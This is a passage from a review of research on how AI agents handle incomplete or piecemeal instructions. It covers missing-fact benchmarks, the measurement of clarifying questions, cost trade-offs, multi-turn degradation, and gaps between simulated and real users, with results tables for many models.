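| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Astra's results fall steadily up to three missing facts, but this is weaker evidence of a curve than it appears because the rows contain different selections of tasks, and the last row has only one task. With 13 tasks, an observed 69% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 87%. In a more dependable comparison on matched tasks, missing facts lowered the pass rate by an average of 19 points across all nine models tested. Astra's results may have declined so gently because it asked for almost exactly as many facts as were missing, while GPT-5.5 asked for about half as many or fewer when one to three were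 missing.

With one fact missing, GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 23 tasks, but in six of those runs it guessed without having obtained all the information it needed. A pass rate therefore overstates how well agents deal with missing facts, because a user can't count on the next guess being right.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) comes closer to a proper curve because it keeps the tasks the same and varies the instructions. It tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on twelve successive upgrades of one software package, with instructions at several levels of detail. Four of these levels can be ordered from least to most detailed: the problem alone, the problem with general expectations and constraints, the problem with concrete expectations and constraints, and the third level with behaviours and acceptance criteria added. In that order, Opus 4.7 passed 63%, 66%, 67% and 74% of the tests for the new features, and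 GPT-5.5 passed 45%, 53%, 68% and 68%. A fifth version of the instructions doesn't fit this order because it used raw release notes and discussions, which differ in kind.

Damage to existing features followed a very different pattern, with most of the improvement coming when the agents received general expectations and constraints as well as the problem. With only the problem, Opus 4.7 broke about twelve working tests for every new-feature test it passed. With the expectations and constraints, it broke about one working test for every seven new-feature tests it passed. GPT-5.5 showed a similar improvement, and further detail made little difference to either model. The size of the improvement may be peculiar to this package, since one faulty component can break thousands of tests and each upgrade starts from the agent's own earlier code.

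Other studies grade the clarity of instructions in different ways. *AmbiBench* (2026) uses four levels for agents that operate phones. One agent scored 65.2% on detailed instructions and zero on ambiguous ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses 69 families of tasks that involve running software systems, and separately varies how clearly an instruction states its intent, its target and how far its effects could spread. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, while cues about how far the damage could spread had little effect.

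Some curves now have more than three points, but none is as well supported as the curves for task length. Their levels also aren't comparable, because three missing facts in an office task don't correspond to any level of detail in a software upgrade.

It is also unclear how well these edits match what people leave out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined how three junior researchers reworded their questions to an AI research agent over two weeks. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first question lacked scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Only 21% lacked more than one of these, whereas 62 of the 100 MCP-Atlas variants in LHAW lack two details.

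Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and tested three research agents. Leaving out the scope or the technical term usually lowered answer quality significantly, while leaving out preferences had less effect. Scores fell further when all three were missing. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources could still fail to notice that the report answered a different question.

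## Clarifying questions and instructions given in pieces

An agent can often get missing information by asking the user. In the online shop, an agent that finds two cards on a customer's file has to notice that it doesn't know which one to refund, ask a question that gets the answer, and then refund the card the customer names. A benchmark that reports only the final success rate can't show which of these steps the agent did badly.

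### Measuring noticing, asking and using the answer

To measure how well an agent notices that a request is incomplete, a researcher mixes complete and incomplete requests and records when the agent asks a question. The two error rates are the share of incomplete requests on which it fails to ask and the share of complete requests on which it asks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details from half of the tasks in a shopping benchmark and a household one, so an agent that always asks scores 50%, as does one that never asks.

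*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores the questions an agent asks. Recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve, and precision is the share of questions that address a real gap. The overall score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

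To measure how well an agent uses the answers to its questions, researchers need three success rates: H with the information hidden, I when the agent can ask for it, and F with the full instruction. The share of the loss that the agent recovers by asking is (I − H)/(F − H). This share also depends on how good the questions were, so to measure only the use of answers, researchers have to supply the missing fact without waiting for the agent to ask.

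### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a question costs the shop and the customer €1 in time, and a refund to the wrong card costs €10 to fix. If the answer always identifies the right card, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. With two equally likely cards, guessing costs €5 on average, so the agent should ask. If the customer's history leaves only a 5% chance that she wants the other card, guessing costs 50 cents on average, and the agent should issue the refund without asking. If answers identify the right card only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%.

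The right policy also depends on how many requests are incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave software agents either a full or a shortened description of a bug, with equal probability, and tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The first two columns of figures below are its results for selected prompts. The last two apply these error rates to 100 refund requests, using the costs above and assuming that a guess is wrong half the time.

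| Model and encouragement to ask | Failed to ask when needed | Asked needlessly | Cost if 20 requests are incomplete | Cost if 5 are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% | €37 | €11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% | €46 | €30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% | €99 | €95 |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 100% | 0% | €100 | €25 |

Needless questions matter most when nearly all requests are clear, so a test in which half are incomplete understates their effect. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, yet it would cost a business less than Sonnet 3.5 if only 5% of requests were incomplete.

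Only the two Sonnet models could tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones well, and only with the right prompt. Under a neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the incomplete descriptions. Stronger encouragement to ask questions made DeepSeek-V2 worse, and it missed 94% of the gaps, up from 31%. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that discovered a gap later would have received no credit.

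### How much the answers help

In their main experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran six models on 500 software repairs under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent received the original description. In the hidden condition, it received a summary that GPT-4o had written to leave out the important details. In the interaction condition, it received the summary and had to question a simulated user who had the missing details.

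Questions raised success significantly for every model, by up to 74% relative to the hidden condition, but no model matched its results with the full description. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. In absolute terms, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the tasks after asking and Haiku 26.8%. (The paper's figures for Sonnet 4 disagree: 41.8% in one passage, about 62% in a breakdown of the same runs.)

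The paper sometimes describes the 80% as the share of the performance gap that questions closed, which is a much stronger claim. An agent that solves 30% of tasks with details hidden, 40% after asking questions and 50% with full information reaches 80% of its full-information rate but closes only half of the gap.

The simulated user also had a list of the files that needed changing, which the full description didn't necessarily include. Sonnet 3.5 asked for these locations on 9% of tasks and solved 60% of those, compared with 38% of the others. Part of the gain from asking may therefore come from file locations that the full description might not have given. The shortened descriptions were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include error messages and code snippets.

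Asking more questions did not reliably help. Under a stricter prompt that required it to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder averaged six per task. Sonnet 4 averaged four and obtained about the same amount of information. It usually searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

### Phone agents that can and cannot ask

*AmbiBench* tests agents on 240 tasks in 25 phone apps. An order at McDonald's illustrates its four levels of clarity.

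| Level | What the instruction contains |
|---|---|
| Detailed | The meal, the drink, "no ice", and each screen to visit |
| Standard | The meal, the drink and "no ice", but no steps |
| Incomplete | The meal only |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" |

AutoGLM, whose success rate fell from 65.2% at the first level to zero at the last, could not ask questions. Fairy, an agent that can, was worse at operating the phone, carrying out 66.7% of the key steps in detailed tasks compared with AutoGLM's 81.3%. But Fairy's best version completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions, and its success rate averaged 40.4% over all four levels, compared with AutoGLM's 35.4%. When the researchers switched off Fairy's questions and retested it on tasks it had completed from incomplete instructions, it failed all of them.

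The fall to zero is partly due to the benchmark's design. Whenever an instruction omits a choice, the user's unstated preference differs from the app's default. If the app defaults to Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero. This stops an agent from passing by luck, but it also makes the most sensible guess fail every time. Real customers often want the default, so agents that can't ask questions would probably do better in ordinary use.

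An agent that can ask questions may still fail to get the information it needs. Qwen3-VL's questions recovered only 2.4% of the missing information on average, although 88.9% of its dialogue followed the benchmark's rules for good questions. Fairy recovered 17.7% but asked more improper questions.

### Results for newer models

Trinh and colleagues tested models from early 2026 on 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory rules. The success rates below are pass@3.

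| Model and domain | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
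| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

Many of these gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking. A rule that counts only early questions would miss most of the model's ability to resolve gaps.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models can do the tasks but lack judgment about when to ask. The low recall supports this, but the drop in success exaggerates the problem. They designed the tasks so that an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time.

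More recent models do well when they know they should ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client. Two copies of the agent then continue separately from that conversation. One builds the software, and the other answers questions about what the client wants, so the copy building the software can't pick up hints from those questions.

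| Model | Understanding of the requirements | Software that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |

Misunderstandings could account for many of Astra's failures, so the gap between the columns doesn't show that the models understood the jobs but couldn't build them. The first column averages over about five requirements per job, while the second requires all of them to work. An agent with an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each of five requirements would understand all five in only 51% of jobs. The study doesn't test whether agents notice on their own that something needs clarifying, because the instructions told them to clarify critical details before they began.

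### The same instruction at once or over several turns

Users often add missing details without being asked, one message at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether spreading the same information over several messages changes the result. They split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One mathematics problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later messages give how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. As a check, the researchers also put all the pieces in a single message as a list.

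They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations. With the list, the models' success rate was 95% of their rate with the original instruction, so rewording did little harm. When the models received one piece at a time, their success rate fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. GPT-4.1 dropped from 97% to 73% on writing code and from 93% to 46% on database queries. The models had an advantage in these conversations because they could propose several answers and passed if any was right.

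Laban and Hayashi divide the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores over ten runs, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A typical model's scores on the same instruction now differed by about 50 points between its better and worse runs.

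The split shows that the models could still solve most of the problems, but not every time. The 112% figure is harder to interpret because, on tasks with only right or wrong answers, an instruction gets roughly the maximum unreliability whenever at least two of its ten runs fail and at least two succeed. If a model's success rate dropped from 95% to 65% on every instruction, its unreliability would rise about eightfold and its aptitude would hardly change.

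The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already performed worse with two pieces, and adding more did not make them much worse, so the decline looks more like a step than a gradual curve. Setting the temperature to zero left unreliability at around 30 points.

The models tended to answer too early, assume the missing details and then stick to their first answer. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's success from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when given the same list without the preceding conversation. Its own earlier replies therefore seem to cause some of its failures, much as wrong totals in the history did in the running-sum experiments.

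These tasks are conversational. Even in the tool-use task, the model only writes the calls and gets back no results that could correct it. An agent that can run its code might recover more often, or it might act on an early assumption before the next message arrives.

Later models still lose accuracy when instructions arrive in pieces, though perhaps less than earlier ones. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compared five models on the same kinds of tasks and found losses of 13.7 percentage points for Luna, 19.3 for GPT-4o and 22.4 for Qwen. The model that scored best on complete instructions did not always lose the least. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), letting models search documents improved their answers but did not remove the loss. Splitting a question into pieces also changes which documents the search finds.

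### Simulated users

Nearly all of these studies use a language model in place of the user, and how it answers affects the measured value of asking questions. If the agent asks "Is there anything else I should know?", a real customer may say no because she has forgotten that she has two cards, while a simulated customer may recite the missing detail because it is in the prompt. The simulation then makes the vague question look useful and overstates the gain from asking.

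*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more details up front, were more polite and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of the role. The people were also playing a part, so they may not have behaved like customers with their own money at stake.

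The error can go in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on challenging ones. The simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

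A simulated user can also answer too narrowly. The one in Trinh and colleagues' study replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about a registered gap, and the one in Pu and colleagues' LHAW answers only questions about the details they removed. Strict replies make scoring reproducible, but an agent can fail completely because it worded a question badly, when a person might have guessed what it needed. Li and colleagues reduce both problems by having a second model check each reply for accuracy and scope before the agent sees it.

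*UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from the agents they test. It measures whether the simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they resemble people, so a high score doesn't show whether gains from asking clarifying questions would carry over to real users.

### Long tasks with missing information

An early wrong guess could do more harm in a long task. Suppose a manager tells an agent to apply "the summer discount" and the shop has two. If the agent guesses wrong, it has to correct five prices in a short task and 500 in a long one, and customers may already have paid some of them. Later steps can also build on the guess, as they do on a wrong tool result. But a longer task also gives the agent more chances to find a record that reveals the right discount.

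No published experiment appears to have varied length and missing information together on otherwise identical tasks, so nobody has measured which effect is larger. To show whether length makes missing information more harmful, such an experiment would need to compare the proportion of successes lost, not the percentage points. For example, an agent might complete 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones when instructions are clear, and guess a missing detail correctly half the time. With the detail missing, it would complete 45% and 25%. The loss is 45 points on short tasks and 25 on long ones, but success halves in both cases, so the missing detail is equally harmful at both lengths.

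In the closest study, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) varies when the missing information arrives. It uses 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and inserts the missing detail after 10% to 90% of the actions that a run with full instructions usually takes. The agents could not ask clarifying questions. The table shows pass@3 on two of the benchmarks.

| Missing detail | Full instruction | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
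|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, where tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, information about the goal helped a great deal at the start and not at all near the end. On SWE-Bench Pro, where runs took up to 121 actions, even late information helped, which contradicts the paper's summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The comparison doesn't show that longer tasks make late information more useful, because the benchmarks differ in much more than length and each result is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

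Delaying the answer did waste more work. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of pre-answer actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 to 10.4. This is an upper limit on the wasted work, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

When agents decided for themselves whether and when to ask for clarification, they asked late or not at all. In 300 runs on office tasks, agents were warned in the prompt that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of runs, with its first question coming on average 50% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.
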